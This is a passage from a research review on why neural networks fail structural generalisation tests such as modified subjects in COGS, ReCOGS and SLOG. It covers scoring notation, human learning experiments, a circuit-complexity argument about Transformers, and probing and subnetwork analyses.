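Wu and colleagues applied their remedies in a new dataset, ReCOGS. It leaves out the redundant symbols and includes joined examples, fronted objects and "um"s, but no participial phrases. It also replaces the position numbers with random ones, used consistently within each example. With five differently numbered versions of each original example, the training set grew from 24,155 examples to 135,547.

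Like SLOG's lenient scoring, the scoring ignores the order of the statements and which numbers are used. `table(46) AND sturdy(46)` matches `table(1) AND sturdy(1)`, because both describe one sturdy table. `table(46) AND sturdy(7)` does not match, because the table and the sturdy thing could be different objects.

Wu and colleagues see it as progress that no test in ReCOGS produces only zeros any more, but Transformers still scored only 4.5% on the subject-modifier test, and LSTMs scored 13.4%.

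The random numbers made the task harder. Both kinds of network did significantly better on ReCOGS_pos, a variant that keeps the position numbers, and Bruns measured 19.7% for the Transformer on modified subjects. Position numbers hindered the networks by tying modifiers to high numbers, but also helped them by providing an easy way to keep track of which noun was which.

Bruns also studied the remaining errors, starting with a hand-written program in RASP, a language whose operations a Transformer can carry out. The program compares each sentence with 19 flat templates, such as a noun phrase followed by a verb and another noun phrase, and never builds a tree. To fit the training examples, it needed an extra rule to ignore nouns that follow a preposition when looking for a verb's agent or theme. It scored 92.2% on modified subjects and 100% on every other test.

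Bruns predicted that a network without the extra rule would choose the noun nearest to the verb, then checked the outputs of ten trained Transformers. For single-verb sentences with the agent before the verb, 765 outputs had the wrong agent and no other error, and in 740 of these the model had chosen the nearest noun. Changing the variable numbers would not correct a model whose output means that the table burned. Outputs with several errors remain unexplained.

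The program also makes high scores harder to interpret, because it does well on ReCOGS_pos without representing constituents. A network could pass these tests the same way.

SLOG also provides evidence against Wu and colleagues' argument. Its training set includes the standalone phrase "the cat on the table", whose logical form contains `cat.nmod.on(x_1, x_4)`, with the same numbers as the cake example. T5 still failed on modified subjects, even under the lenient scoring that Li and colleagues used. However, both remedies were fairly weak, because the 100 standalone phrases with prepositional modifiers made up only 0.3% of the training set, and lenient scoring did not change what the models learned, since they still trained on outputs with position numbers.

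On other tests, the lenient scoring gives Wu and colleagues considerable support. For centre embedding at depth three, it raised T5's score from 0% to 64% and LLaMA's from 0% to 51%. It also raised LLaMA's score on modified subjects from 12% to 29%. So the notation caused some of the zeros under exact match, though not T5's failure on modified subjects.

Variable numbers also cannot explain why BART failed on modified subjects in Yao and Koller's tree-writing and word-class tasks, whose outputs contain no variables.

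### Logical forms without variables

If variable numbers cause so much trouble, a natural solution is to get rid of them. Qiu and colleagues proposed a version of COGS in 2022 that puts each verb's arguments inside brackets, and models scored much better on it. Wu and colleagues object that it changes the meaning of some sentences:

```
A zebra needed to walk.

With variables      zebra(x_1) AND need.agent(..., x_1)
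                    AND need.xcomp(...) AND walk.agent(..., x_1)

Without variables   need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra))
```

`xcomp` marks what the zebra needs to do, and the dots replace the variables for the two events. In the first version, `x_1` is the agent of both verbs, so the zebra that has the need is also the one that would do the walking. The second version mentions "zebra" twice without linking the two mentions, so it could also mean that one zebra needed another zebra to walk. For the same reason, it cannot properly represent "A zebra saw itself". Wu and colleagues consider keeping track of who is who one of the deepest problems in interpreting language, and they think the high scores on the second version are partly illusory.

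Li and colleagues agree that the variable-free notation is ambiguous, but they generated SLOG in it first and then converted the dataset to the original notation. The conversion is reliable because no sentence in SLOG repeats a noun, so two mentions of "zebra" in a variable-free form must refer to the same animal. They still recommend the original notation for testing. The restriction on repeated nouns removes the ambiguity from the dataset, but a model that writes variable-free forms never has to indicate that both mentions refer to the same zebra.

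One reviewer of the ReCOGS paper worried that researchers would keep reformatting the data just to raise scores. Wu and colleagues accept the risk but argue that reformatting is legitimate if the new logical forms are true in exactly the same circumstances as the old ones, a condition the variable-free version does not meet.

### Whether the training data settle the rule

Wu and colleagues also raise an objection about the training data. Because modifiers in the COGS training set occur only on objects, a learner could reasonably conclude that the language does not allow them on subjects. Many languages treat subjects and objects differently in other respects, such as case marking and definiteness. If that conclusion fits the data as well as the intended one, even an ideal learner might fail the test. Wu and colleagues put this forward cautiously and still think the test is worth using.

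They base the objection on a standard of fairness that Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2019. The standard uses a hypothetical simple learner that memorises the kinds of input each operation received in training. In the hedgehog example, the operation that joins a subject to a verb phrase receives a new noun of a familiar kind, so the test is fair. In the cake example, the same operation receives a noun phrase whose logical form differs in kind from that of any subject in training, so the test is unfair.

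Moisio and colleagues reply that this standard is too strict. By their reading, all three structural tests in COGS do not meet it, and if fairness required it, nobody could expect structural generalisation from any model. They add that Geiger and colleagues call the standard sufficient for fairness in one place and a minimal requirement in another. If it is only sufficient, a test could fail to meet it and still be fair.

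Whether a sentence counts as new also depends on how one describes it. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) gives every part of a COGS meaning an address of grammatical labels. A modifier on a theme, such as "on the plate" in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", has the address `theme.nmod_on`. The modifier in "A cat on a mat ate a fish" has the address `agent.nmod_on`, which is missing from the training set. If a learner keeps only the last label, the two addresses become the same, and examples of one count as examples of the other. But a learner could also keep the addresses separate and still fit the data.

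"The cake on the table burned" isn't new under this description, because the cake is the theme of "burned" and its modifier has the familiar address `theme.nmod_on`. The sentence is new only when described by grammatical position, because the theme is now the subject.

Kim and Smolensky (2024), in *Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language*, respond to the fairness objection by arguing that a test of a learner's biases has to leave more than one rule open, because otherwise the data would decide the answer. Such a test also needs evidence that people choose the rule the designers expect. If they do, it is fair to ask whether a model generalises as people do.

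### What people infer from incomplete examples

Some of the evidence on recursion comes from an artificial language without meanings. McCoy, Culbertson and colleagues (*Infinite use of finite means?*, 2021) taught 103 adults sequences such as "gri djirn vi fo cholm klo". Each word in the first half determines its partner in the second half, so "gri" goes with "klo", "djirn" with "cholm" and "vi" with "fo". This sequence has two levels of centre embedding, the most anyone saw in training, but the test included sequences with three.

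Only 30 participants learned the pattern well enough to score at least 75% on sequences with two levels. Those 30 accepted 87% of the correct sequences with three levels, although a rule limited to two levels would have rejected all of them. They also rejected 78% of the incorrect sequences with three levels, so they weren't just accepting anything long. This shows that people who learn such a pattern tend to extend it by one level, which is far short of the twelve levels in COGS. The participants could also see the whole sequence while they decided. Ojima and Okanoya, in *Children’s Learning of a Semantics-Free Artificial Grammar with Center Embedding*, used a game to show that some children can learn a language of this kind too, though that doesn't show that they can extend it to new depths.

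Kim and Smolensky tested modifiers directly by teaching adult English speakers a language with eight invented words, which described short videos of shapes hopping or hitting one another. The verb came first, then the subject and the object, and the only adjective came after its noun. In training, the adjective modified only grammatical objects. Participants then had to describe new videos, some of which required the adjective to modify the subject.

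In the first experiment, the adjective meant "blue". Of 68 participants, 26 gave perfect answers to the repeated training items, and the analysis included only those 26. They gave the expected answer to 88% of the items that needed a modified subject. The obvious objection is that English speakers already know that "blue" can modify the subject of a sentence.

In the second experiment, the adjective therefore meant that a shape cracked as a result of the collision. English can express this kind of result for an object, as in "The man wiped the table clean", but not for a subject. "The man wiped the table exhausted" can't mean that the wiping exhausted him. Of 112 participants, 55 learned the language well enough to be included in the analysis, and they gave the expected answer to 68% of the items with a modified subject. About 47% of these participants put the adjective on subjects every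 time it was needed, while 13% never did.

These results weaken the fairness objection considerably. Most of the successful learners extended the adjective to subjects at least some of the time, even when English discouraged it. But a minority consistently followed the restrictive rule, so people can evidently reach that conclusion too. The participants also had a lifetime of experience with English, which a network trained from scratch on COGS lacks. Giving the adjective an unusual meaning stops participants from copying an English sentence, but it does not remove a general habit of treating subjects and objects alike.

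The human test was also easier because it used a single adjective instead of a prepositional phrase, which adds a second noun that a learner could mistake for the subject. Kim and Smolensky chose the adjective after a pilot study with prepositional phrases, in which only 10% of participants learned the language. Kumon and colleagues found in their translation tests that adjectives were easier for networks as well.

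## The view that Transformers cannot evaluate deeply nested structure

The explanations so far assume that a Transformer could interpret the new sentences if it learned the right rules. Wei (2026) disputes this in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, arguing that interpreting a nested sentence takes a series of steps that grows with the depth of nesting, and that a Transformer cannot learn to carry out a long enough series. If so, better training and fairer tests might raise scores but would never remove the failure.

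### A definition with no limit on depth

Researchers have exact results about which problems a Transformer can solve, but they have described structural generalisation only through examples and tests. Wei therefore starts with a definition. It assumes a finite set of values and a finite set of operations, each of which turns one or more values into another. An expression is either a single value or an operation applied to smaller expressions, and one evaluates it from the inside outwards:

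```
value of a          =  a
value of g(e1, e2)  =  g(value of e1, value of e2)
```

A system has structural generalisation, in this sense, only if it gets every possible expression right, however deep the nesting.

People would not meet this standard, since they struggle with even three levels of centre embedding. Wei replies that the existing tests already disregard human limits. The tests go up to depth 12 because Li and colleagues wanted to measure knowledge of a language's rules, and a rule that holds at depth 12 should also hold at 13. Wei's reading of the depth tests is fair, but they make up only two of the 21 tests in COGS and six of the 17 in SLOG. Most of the others, including the subject-modifier test, change something other than depth.

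An ordinary computer program with hand-written rules would satisfy the definition. Wei therefore adds that the interesting case is a system that learns the rules from a finite set of examples.

### A sentence made of "true" and "false"

To find out how hard such evaluation can be, Wei uses a tiny fragment of English. It has two basic sentences, "true" and "false", and three ways to build longer ones: "both ... and ...", "either ... or ..." and "it is not the case that ...". One of its sentences is "either both true and it is not the case that false or false", which is easier to read with brackets:

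```
[either [both true and [it is not the case that false]] or false]

1. it is not the case that false    →  true
2. both true and true               →  true
3. either true or false             →  true
```

Step 2 needs the result of step 1, and step 3 needs the result of step 2. Deeper nesting makes the series longer.

In logical notation the same sentence is (1 ∧ (¬0)) ∨ 0, where 1 is true, 0 is false, and the symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". Every formula of this kind has a counterpart in the English fragment, so a system that could evaluate all the sentences could also evaluate all the formulas. Evaluating the sentences is therefore at least as hard as evaluating the formulas. Computer scientists call this argument a reduction. Buss proved in 1987 that evaluating the formulas is among the hardest problems in a class called NC1. Natural languages generally have words for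 "and", "or" and "not" that can nest in this way.

### NC1, TC0 and the depth of a circuit

NC1 and TC0 are classes of problems, defined by the circuits that can solve them. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes one bit from other bits. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is how many steps must happen one after another. In both classes, the number of gates may grow no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input.

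| Class | What a gate can do | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| NC1 | Combine a fixed number of bits, such as two | May grow with the logarithm of the input length |
| TC0 | Check whether at least a given number of its inputs are 1, with any number of inputs | Fixed, however long the input |

The depth of an NC1 circuit grows logarithmically with the length of its input, so a circuit for a million symbols need only be about twice as deep as one for a thousand. TC0 circuits stay the same depth however long the input is. They are good at counting, and *Applicative theories can count* (Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis, 2026) characterises the functions they compute using a rule for counting bits.

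A Transformer resembles a TC0 circuit because it has the same number of layers for every input, each layer processes all the words at once, and attention pools information from any number of words. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a Transformer with fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0 if it answers immediately. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no such network can evaluate every sentence in the true-and-false fragment, however it is trained.

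Wei describes the reduction's translation from formulas into English as replacing one symbol at a time, which needs a small repair. "∧" stands between the two parts it joins, but "both" stands in front of them, so a translator has to find where the first part begins. It can do this by counting brackets, and TC0 circuits can count, so the argument still works.

### Whether the two classes differ

Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most complexity theorists assume that the reverse is false, but apparently nobody had proved it by November 2026. *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages*, a paper from that month, discusses what could witness "any separation" of the two classes, which implies that the question was still open.

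The assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ is standard but unproven, and other standard assumptions in complexity theory had mixed results that autumn. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work must grow with the size of the matrices, was 2. OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. Proofs from the same week confirmed most researchers' expectation that VP and VNP, algebraic relatives of P and NP, are different. Proving that TC0 and NC1 differ would strengthen Wei's argument, which would lose its basis if they were proved equal.

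### What a model can learn from written-out steps

The fixed-depth limit applies to networks that answer immediately. A model that writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, reads them back in, so it can do more computation by writing more. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Transformers that can write a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, including evaluating any true-and-false formula. T5 and the other models in the COGS experiments also write their output one token at a time, but they can't write intermediate steps because every token has to be part of the answer.

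That result is about what a network could do if somebody set its weights by hand. For what a network can learn from examples, Wei relies on *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* by Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026). Its co-authors include Yao and Koller, who showed that BART and T5 fail on new structures. The paper studies an idealised learner that sees every worked example up to some length and picks a simple Transformer that fits them all. If the vocabulary is fixed and the model encodes word positions in one of the usual ways, the paper proves that this Transformer is guaranteed to be right on longer examples only for problems in TC0.

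Evaluating nested sentences is as hard as any problem in NC1. If NC1 is larger than TC0, the task lies outside TC0, and Wei concludes that a Transformer cannot learn to do it at every length, even with a chain of thought.

For a problem outside TC0, Kraus and colleagues prove only that there is some way of lengthening the test examples that will keep the learner failing, no matter how far one extends its training. They do not say how much longer the test examples must be, so the proof does not imply that a network trained on phrases nested two deep will fail at depth three.

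The format of the steps also matters. Suppose a model must decide whether 1101 contains an even or an odd number of ones. Kraus and colleagues tested a format in which the model writes "even, odd, even, odd", stopping when it has written one more word than there are ones. The last word is the answer. The model only has to compare two counts, and small Transformers trained this way did well on strings up to twice as long as those in training, while those trained with an ordinary step-by-step format did not.

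A model needs more help to evaluate formulas, because it has to return to particular symbols. Kraus and colleagues put a unique label, or signpost, next to each symbol so that the model can refer to it by name. They prove that, given unlimited signposts and steps that record each change of a value, a Transformer can learn to imitate any computer program and remain correct at greater lengths. In their experiments, a network of 25 million parameters learned to evaluate formulas of length up to 30, and signposts markedly improved its accuracy on longer ones, up to length 60. Adding numbers as signposts to the prompt also generally helped three pretrained models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, especially on longer formulas.

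Wei rejects signposts as a solution because they would require an unlimited vocabulary, and the definition requires finite means. This objection is weaker for real models, which can read only a limited amount of text at once. Kraus and colleagues calculate that the number of signposts need only be half that limit.

Another possibility is to add layers as the input gets longer. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that Transformers can recognise every regular language if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Regular languages are those that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, and some are as hard as anything in NC1. A network could get the extra depth by running the same layers repeatedly before it answers. Wei considers it an open question whether such a network would learn the right solution in training. Changing a single symbol in a deeply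 nested formula can often reverse the answer, and Hahn and Rofin found in 2024 that training biases Transformers against functions this sensitive.

### A program that never builds a tree

Bruns wrote the flat-template program for ReCOGS_pos to see whether a Transformer could do the task at all. The program is written in RASP, and software can convert RASP programs into network weights, so a Transformer can achieve the program's scores of 92.2% on modified subjects and 100% on both recursion tests.

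Given "The cake on the table burned", the program first labels each word with its possible word classes, including the type of verb. It then compares the sentence with all 19 templates at once, treating "the cake" and a name like "Noah" alike. One template is a noun phrase followed by a verb like "burned". Because of the extra rule for nouns after prepositions, the program skips "the table" when it looks for the noun that goes with the verb. It then writes the logical form one token at a time, rereading its output before each new token.

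The program handles recursion without difficulty because each nested phrase in these tests comes at the end of the one before. For "the ball in the bottle on the table", it writes that the ball is in the bottle and then that the bottle is on the table. Twelve levels of nesting require more repetitions of the same step, but the program never has to set aside an unfinished phrase and return to it. According to Bruns, the only limits on depth are the software that runs the program and the system for numbering positions, which is easy to extend.

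This does not contradict the complexity argument, because the two results concern different tasks. Wei's proof requires correct answers at every depth, whereas Bruns tested sentences of at most 12 levels. A fixed-depth circuit can give the right answers for any finite set of sentences, if only by storing the answers. More importantly, the sentences in COGS seem easier. In the true-and-false fragment, both halves of a "both ... and ..." sentence can contain further nesting, and the system has to reduce each half to a single value before continuing. COGS has no such sentences, and the required output is a logical form, which records how the parts are related without evaluating them.

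The definition itself fits COGS imperfectly because it draws all values from a finite set, while logical forms get longer as sentences do. Wei lists as an open question which COGS and SLOG tests are hard in the sense of the proof. The program suggests that neither of the two recursion tests in COGS is hard in that sense.

### The error that one rule prevents

Wei compares what a Transformer learns to a mirage because it matches the real rule on every tested sentence but departs from it on more complex ones. No finite test could expose a perfect mirage in any learner, including a person, because a finite number of right answers never proves that the learner has an unlimited rule. Wrong answers can reveal more, and the program gave Bruns a way to predict them.

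Without its extra rule, the program would choose the noun nearest to the verb, a mistake known as an attraction error. Bruns expected trained Transformers to do the same. The prediction would have failed if the errors had affected other parts of the logical form just as often, or if the networks had chosen some other wrong noun.

Bruns examined 767 outputs with a single mistake. In all but two, the mistake was in the agent, and about 97% of these agent errors named the nearest noun, as predicted. For seven of the ten networks, all of them did. In 22 cases the subject contained two nested phrases, as in "the baby on a tray in the house", so there were two possible wrong nouns. The network output the nearer one every time.

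The program also suggested that networks should have trouble with sentences like "Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish", where the modifier belongs to the recipient and a flat pattern has to skip "the mat" to find the fish. Bruns tested networks on such sentences, and they averaged 13%, with very large differences between runs. Adding these sentences to the training set did not significantly change the networks' scores on modified subjects, which went from 19.7% to 22%. A network that had learned a general rule for noun phrases from the new examples should have improved more.

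These results come from small networks with two encoder and two decoder layers, and the prediction covers only outputs with a single mistake. But the results make it likely that the networks could have expressed a better solution than the one they learned. Bruns took the 19 templates from sentence types in the training set and needed the extra rule to fit training sentences with modified objects, so a network could have learned both the templates and the rule from the training examples. However, the program is given the word classes, which a network would also have to learn.

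### More layers and the same failure

If a lack of depth caused the failure on modified subjects, additional layers should help. Csordás and colleagues argued in 2022 that a network needs at least as many layers as there are levels in the tree of the sentence. By that measure, two layers are too few even for the cake example. Bruns trained networks with three and four layers to check:

| Layers in the encoder and in the decoder | Accuracy on modified subjects (%) |
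|---|---|
| 2 | 19.7 |
| 3 | 16.2 |
| 4 | 19.3 |

Bruns reports that in 2024 Petty and colleagues trained Transformers with up to 32 layers on COGS, and scores on its structural tests stayed near zero. This shows that adding layers is not enough to fix the failure on sentences as short as those in the subject-modifier test. It does not refute the complexity argument, since any fixed number of layers, including 32, would be too few for a deep enough sentence.

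The test sentences do not need more depth than the training sentences. In the bracketed trees at the start of this report, "Noah ate the cake on the plate" has five levels, from the whole sentence down to "the plate", while "The cake on the table burned" has four. A network that interprets the first sentence correctly has carried out at least as much nested computation as the second requires. Similarly, in SLOG, a Transformer trained from scratch saw centre-embedded sentences at depth four and still got every such sentence wrong at depth three.

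Wei's own analysis points to the same conclusion. Wei divides every rule of language into two sides, one for which words combine and one for what the combination means. The complexity result concerns only the second side, which AM-Parser's designers build in. Wei compares this to giving a student half the answers to an exam. But a model that takes "The cake on the table burned" to mean that the table burned has linked the verb to the wrong noun, which is a mistake on the first side. Wei regards that side as learnable and leaves its complexity to future work. BART also failed on modified subjects when it only had to write a tree or name the word classes, which doesn't require computing meanings.

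The limit more plausibly explains failures on the deepest centre-embedded sentences in SLOG, such as extended versions of "the mouse that the cat that the dog chased held". A model has to leave one clause of these sentences unfinished while it deals with another, and every Transformer that Li and colleagues tested scored zero from depth five onwards. But Bruns did not write a program for SLOG, and nobody has shown that these sentences are as hard as the true-and-false formulas.

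## Whether models miss the structure of a sentence or fail to use it

If a network interprets "The cake on the table burned" to mean that the table burned, the error could come from its encoder or its decoder. The encoder may not represent "the cake on the table" as one unit headed by "cake", or it may do so and the decoder may not use that information. Both failures produce the same output, so researchers have to examine the numbers inside the network to tell them apart.

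### Reading structure out of BART

The usual method is probing. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the vectors (lists of numbers) that a network computes for each word. The network does not change while the probe is trained. If the probe succeeds, the vectors probably contain information about the property.

Yao and Koller trained two kinds of probe on the output of BART's encoder. One kind took the vectors at the two ends of a string of words and predicted what type of constituent the string was, if any. For example, "the cake on the table" is a noun phrase, while "the table burned" is not a constituent of the test sentence. The other kind took the vectors of two words and predicted the semantic role that connects them, if any. The role is theme for "burned" and "cake", and there is none for "burned" and "table".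 Yao and Koller counted a sentence as correct only if all the predictions for it were correct.

Some probes learned only from the COGS training set. Others also learned from 60% of the sentences in the generalisation tests, so they had examples of the new structures. As a control, Yao and Koller gave this second group random vectors in place of BART's. The figures are percentages of sentences:

| Probe | Vectors | Structures in the probe's training data | Modifier on subject | Nested clauses | Nested prepositional phrases | 18 lexical tests |
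|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic roles | BART | old and new | 82 | 91 | 92 | 100 |
| Semantic roles | random | old and new | 25 | 0 | 65 | 90 |
| Semantic roles | BART | old only | 0 | 5 | 27 | 94 |
| Constituents | BART | old and new | 85 | 80 | 83 | 100 |
| Constituents | random | old and new | 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Constituents | BART | old only | 0 | 0 | 7 | 92 |

Yao and Koller conclude that BART's encoder captures the necessary information but its decoder does not learn to use it for new structures. This conclusion calls for caution because they probed the encoder after pretraining but before any fine-tuning on COGS. Modified subjects were therefore not new to it, and the result is weak evidence about what a network trained from scratch on COGS represents.

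The other reason is that the probes trained only on the old structures failed just as BART did, even though they used the same vectors and had no decoder. If BART represented the link between a verb and its subject in the same way with and without a modifier, a probe trained on simple subjects should have recognised the link in modified ones. Either the representation differs between the two cases, or the probes learned shortcuts of their own. The vectors contain the information, but perhaps not in a form that a decoder or probe can learn to use from the old structures alone.

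### What a successful probe can show

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give every word in the vocabulary a random label and train the probe to predict it. The labels have nothing to do with language, so the probe can only memorise them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the way to tell whether a probe's score reflects the network.

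Hewitt and Liang tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, an early pretrained network. A simple linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the task with random labels. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on the real task was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Such probes are commonly restrained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, but it did not reliably help. Yao and Koller's probes had 1,024 hidden units and light dropout, so they were the kind that memorises easily.

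Yao and Koller's random vectors partly serve as a control task. The control works well for constituents, since the probe learned almost nothing about them from random vectors. It works less well for semantic roles, because the probe got 65% of the sentences with nested prepositional phrases right using random vectors. The vocabulary may have helped the probe. They mention that COGS uses separate sets of nouns inside and outside prepositional phrases, so "table" appears only after a preposition. A probe that merely recognised the word could rule it out as the thing that burned.

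Even a clean probing result shows only that the information is present in the network. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that networks also encode properties that are not useful for their task. In one experiment, a probe recovered a property well above chance even though the property varied at random and could not have helped with the task.

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover which word depends on which from 32 pretrained Transformers of up to eight billion parameters. They then tested the models on pairs of sentences, only one of which was grammatical. Models whose syntax was easier to recover were not significantly better at preferring the grammatical sentence. For some of the hardest pairs, the researchers checked only the link that mattered, such as the one between a subject and its verb. The probe's success or failure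 at finding that link matched the model's success or failure at choosing the right sentence in only 40% to 60% of cases, about what chance would produce.

### Giving the model the correct tree

If the decoder lacks only a clear statement of the structure, supplying one should help. Yao and Koller retrained and tested BART on correct trees, written as labelled brackets, instead of plain sentences. Its score stayed at 0% on modified subjects, rose from 0% to 5% on nested clauses, fell from 12% to 8% on nested prepositional phrases, and rose from 91% to 93% on the lexical tests. Training BART on syntactic tasks as well, or using the syntax to restrict the encoder's attention, also made no real difference to its score on modified subjects.

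This is better evidence than the probes that something goes wrong after the structure is available, but it doesn't show that BART learned what the brackets mean. The brackets are extra tokens in the input, and a rule that ignores them and takes the nearest noun still fits every training sentence. AM-Parser and LeAR can't ignore the tree, because they build the meaning by following it.

### Questions that a word-order rule can answer

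Yao and Koller also turned COGS into a question-answering task, QA-COGS-base, in which the answer is always a string of words from the sentence. After "The cake on the plate burned", the question is "What was burned?" and the answer is "the cake on the plate". The training questions had modifiers only on objects, as before. This time the models did well:

| Model | Modifier on subject | Nested clauses | Nested prepositional phrases | 18 lexical tests |
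|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 99 | 59 | 69 | 95 |
| T5 | 100 | 95 | 97 | 100 |

T5 may have had an advantage over BART because its earlier training included question answering. But both could have used a rule that Yao and Koller point out, that the subject is everything to the left of the verb. For a question about the object, a model can copy everything to the right of the verb. These rules work for a phrase of any length. They also don't require the model to decide which noun the verb applies to, which it gets wrong in logical forms, because an answer that contains both "cake" and "plate" does not show which of them burned.

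A harder version, QA-COGS-disamb, removes this way out. In half of it, the number of a verb determines what a relative clause describes. The question is always "What is the theme of cooked?", and these are the answers:

| Sentence begins | "...that was cooked" | "...that were cooked" |
|---|---|---|
| Noah ate the cakes beside a plate... | a plate | the cakes beside a plate |
| Noah ate the cake beside plates... | the cake beside plates | plates |

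Word order is the same in all four cases, so the model cannot use position to find the answer and has to compare the verb with the two nouns. The other half of the dataset uses tense in the same way. In "Oliver said that Noah discovers a boy and slept", Oliver is the one who slept, because "slept" matches the tense of "said". If the last word is "sleeps", the subject is Noah instead.

Yao and Koller trained the models on three of the four combinations and tested them on the fourth. T5 scored 22% on the relative-clause sentences and 16% on the tense sentences, while BART scored 14% and 37%. Sentence length cannot explain the low scores, because training and test sentences were about equally long. BART's scores are hard to interpret because it averaged only 74% on new relative-clause sentences of the familiar combinations, with large differences between runs. T5 scored 100% on those sentences.

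T5 did worse than it would have by choosing at random between the two candidate phrases, which suggests that it had learned a wrong rule. For example, suppose the combination missing from training is "plates" with "were". A model could fit all the training examples, which cover the other three combinations, by giving the longer answer whenever "plates" or "were" appears and the shorter one otherwise. This rule is always wrong on the missing combination. A similar rule exists whichever combination is missing. T5 had probably learned a good deal about English agreement in pretraining, but it could fit the fine-tuning data without using that knowledge.

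Yao and Koller also tested a version of BART that could only choose the start and end of its answer. It scored 0% on the relative clauses and 6% on the tense sentences. When they restricted its choice to constituents in the correct tree, it scored 100% on both. They present this result only for comparison, because the correct tree already rules out many wrong answers. Still, the tree helped when it was used to restrict the answer, but made almost no difference as extra input for the parsing task.

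### Isolating part of a network and removing its syntax

Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, avoided some of the problems with probes by changing the network and observing the effect on its output. They trained small Transformers from scratch so that the networks could not have learned the new structures in pretraining. The networks learned either to translate English into Japanese or to write logical forms, from 80,000 sentences in which only direct objects had prepositional modifiers. The tests put the modifiers on indirect objects or subjects.

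They first looked for a subnetwork, a part of the trained network that might handle the new structures better than the whole. To find it, they trained a mask that keeps some weights and sets the others to zero, without changing the weights it keeps. The mask learned from half of the test sentences, and Kumon and Yanaka measured accuracy on the other half:

| Task | Modified indirect object: whole network | Modified indirect object: subnetwork | Modified subject: whole network | Modified subject: subnetwork |
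|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 47.0 | 91.4 | 0.0 | 57.0 |
| Logical forms | 55.3 | 91.2 | 0.1 | 12.4 |

The subnetworks kept roughly half to two thirds of the weights and still scored at least 94% on familiar sentences. So the network contained much of what it needed for modified indirect objects, but the remaining weights interfered. The evidence is weaker for modified subjects, where the 57% result varied by 19 points between runs, and in the task most like COGS the subnetwork got seven out of eight sentences wrong. The mask also had 15,000 examples of new structures to learn from, which raises the same worry as a powerful probe, although earlier work suggests that masks learn little of a task by themselves.

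Kumon and Yanaka then asked what the subnetworks relied on. They labelled the words where phrases begin and end, and used a method called LEACE to alter the network's vectors, layer by layer, so that no linear classifier could recover the labels. They did the same for dependency relations, such as the link between a verb and its subject. They confirmed that the altered vectors still contained most of the information needed to translate single words.

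When Kumon and Yanaka removed all information about phrase boundaries, the subnetworks' accuracy on the new structures fell almost to zero, so the subnetworks did use syntax. They then removed only the boundaries of modified indirect objects. A network that builds meanings from constituents should fail on all sentences with such objects, but accuracy fell by much less than that. They conclude that the subnetwork also used a solution that does not depend on this structure, and they call its algorithm partly non-compositional. In translation, the subnetwork seems to have learned that solution within the first 200 of 500 passes through the training data, while the part that relies on syntax kept improving.

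With modified subjects, removing the boundaries of the subject phrases lowered accuracy almost as much as removing all boundaries. Removing the boundaries of modified direct objects raised accuracy considerably, especially for logical forms. This fits the idea that the subnetwork could process a modified noun phrase as a subject, but that what it had learned about objects interfered.

The argument depends on LEACE removing what it was meant to remove. LEACE deletes only information that a linear classifier can read, and a network might rebuild the boundaries of one type of phrase from what it still represents about phrases in general. Kumon and Yanaka reply that removing all boundaries left the networks almost unable to do the task, so little of the information can have been in a form that LEACE misses. This is better evidence against information surviving in such a form than against rebuilding.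 *The Heuristic Core (2024)* gives another reason not to treat a subnetwork as a separate algorithm. In a model trained on MNLI, the same nine attention heads (components that each control which words the model draws information from) appeared in every subnetwork, whether or not it generalised, and several of them matched words that the two sentences shared.

### Structure that larger models do use

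Pretrained language models usually handle modified subjects well, so researchers can study what they rely on to do so. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) examines the smallest version of GPT-2, which has four attention heads that tend to link verbs to their subjects. After "The flower by the bed is", the model should prefer "blooming" to "made", since flowers bloom and beds are made. GPT-2 averaged 0.94 over such sentences, on a scale from 0 (it treats the bed as the subject) to 1 (it treats the flower as the subject).

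Timkey and Linzen then forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun. The average fell to 0.72, so the model still mostly favoured the right one. On this measure, the effect was not reliably larger than when they did the same to four random heads, though on another measure it was. The heads look like the place where GPT-2 stores the link, but the model evidently has other ways to find the subject, and a probe could give a similarly false impression.

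McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, report stronger evidence that models use structure. They test whether a sentence's vector behaves like a sum of words paired with roles:

```
vector = W(f1 ⊗ r1 + f2 ⊗ r2 + ...) + b
```

Each `f` is a vector for a word, and each `r` is a vector for its role, such as subject or object. The operation ⊗ ties the word to its role by multiplying every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. `W` and `b` then convert the sum into the network's format. Without the roles, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same sum.

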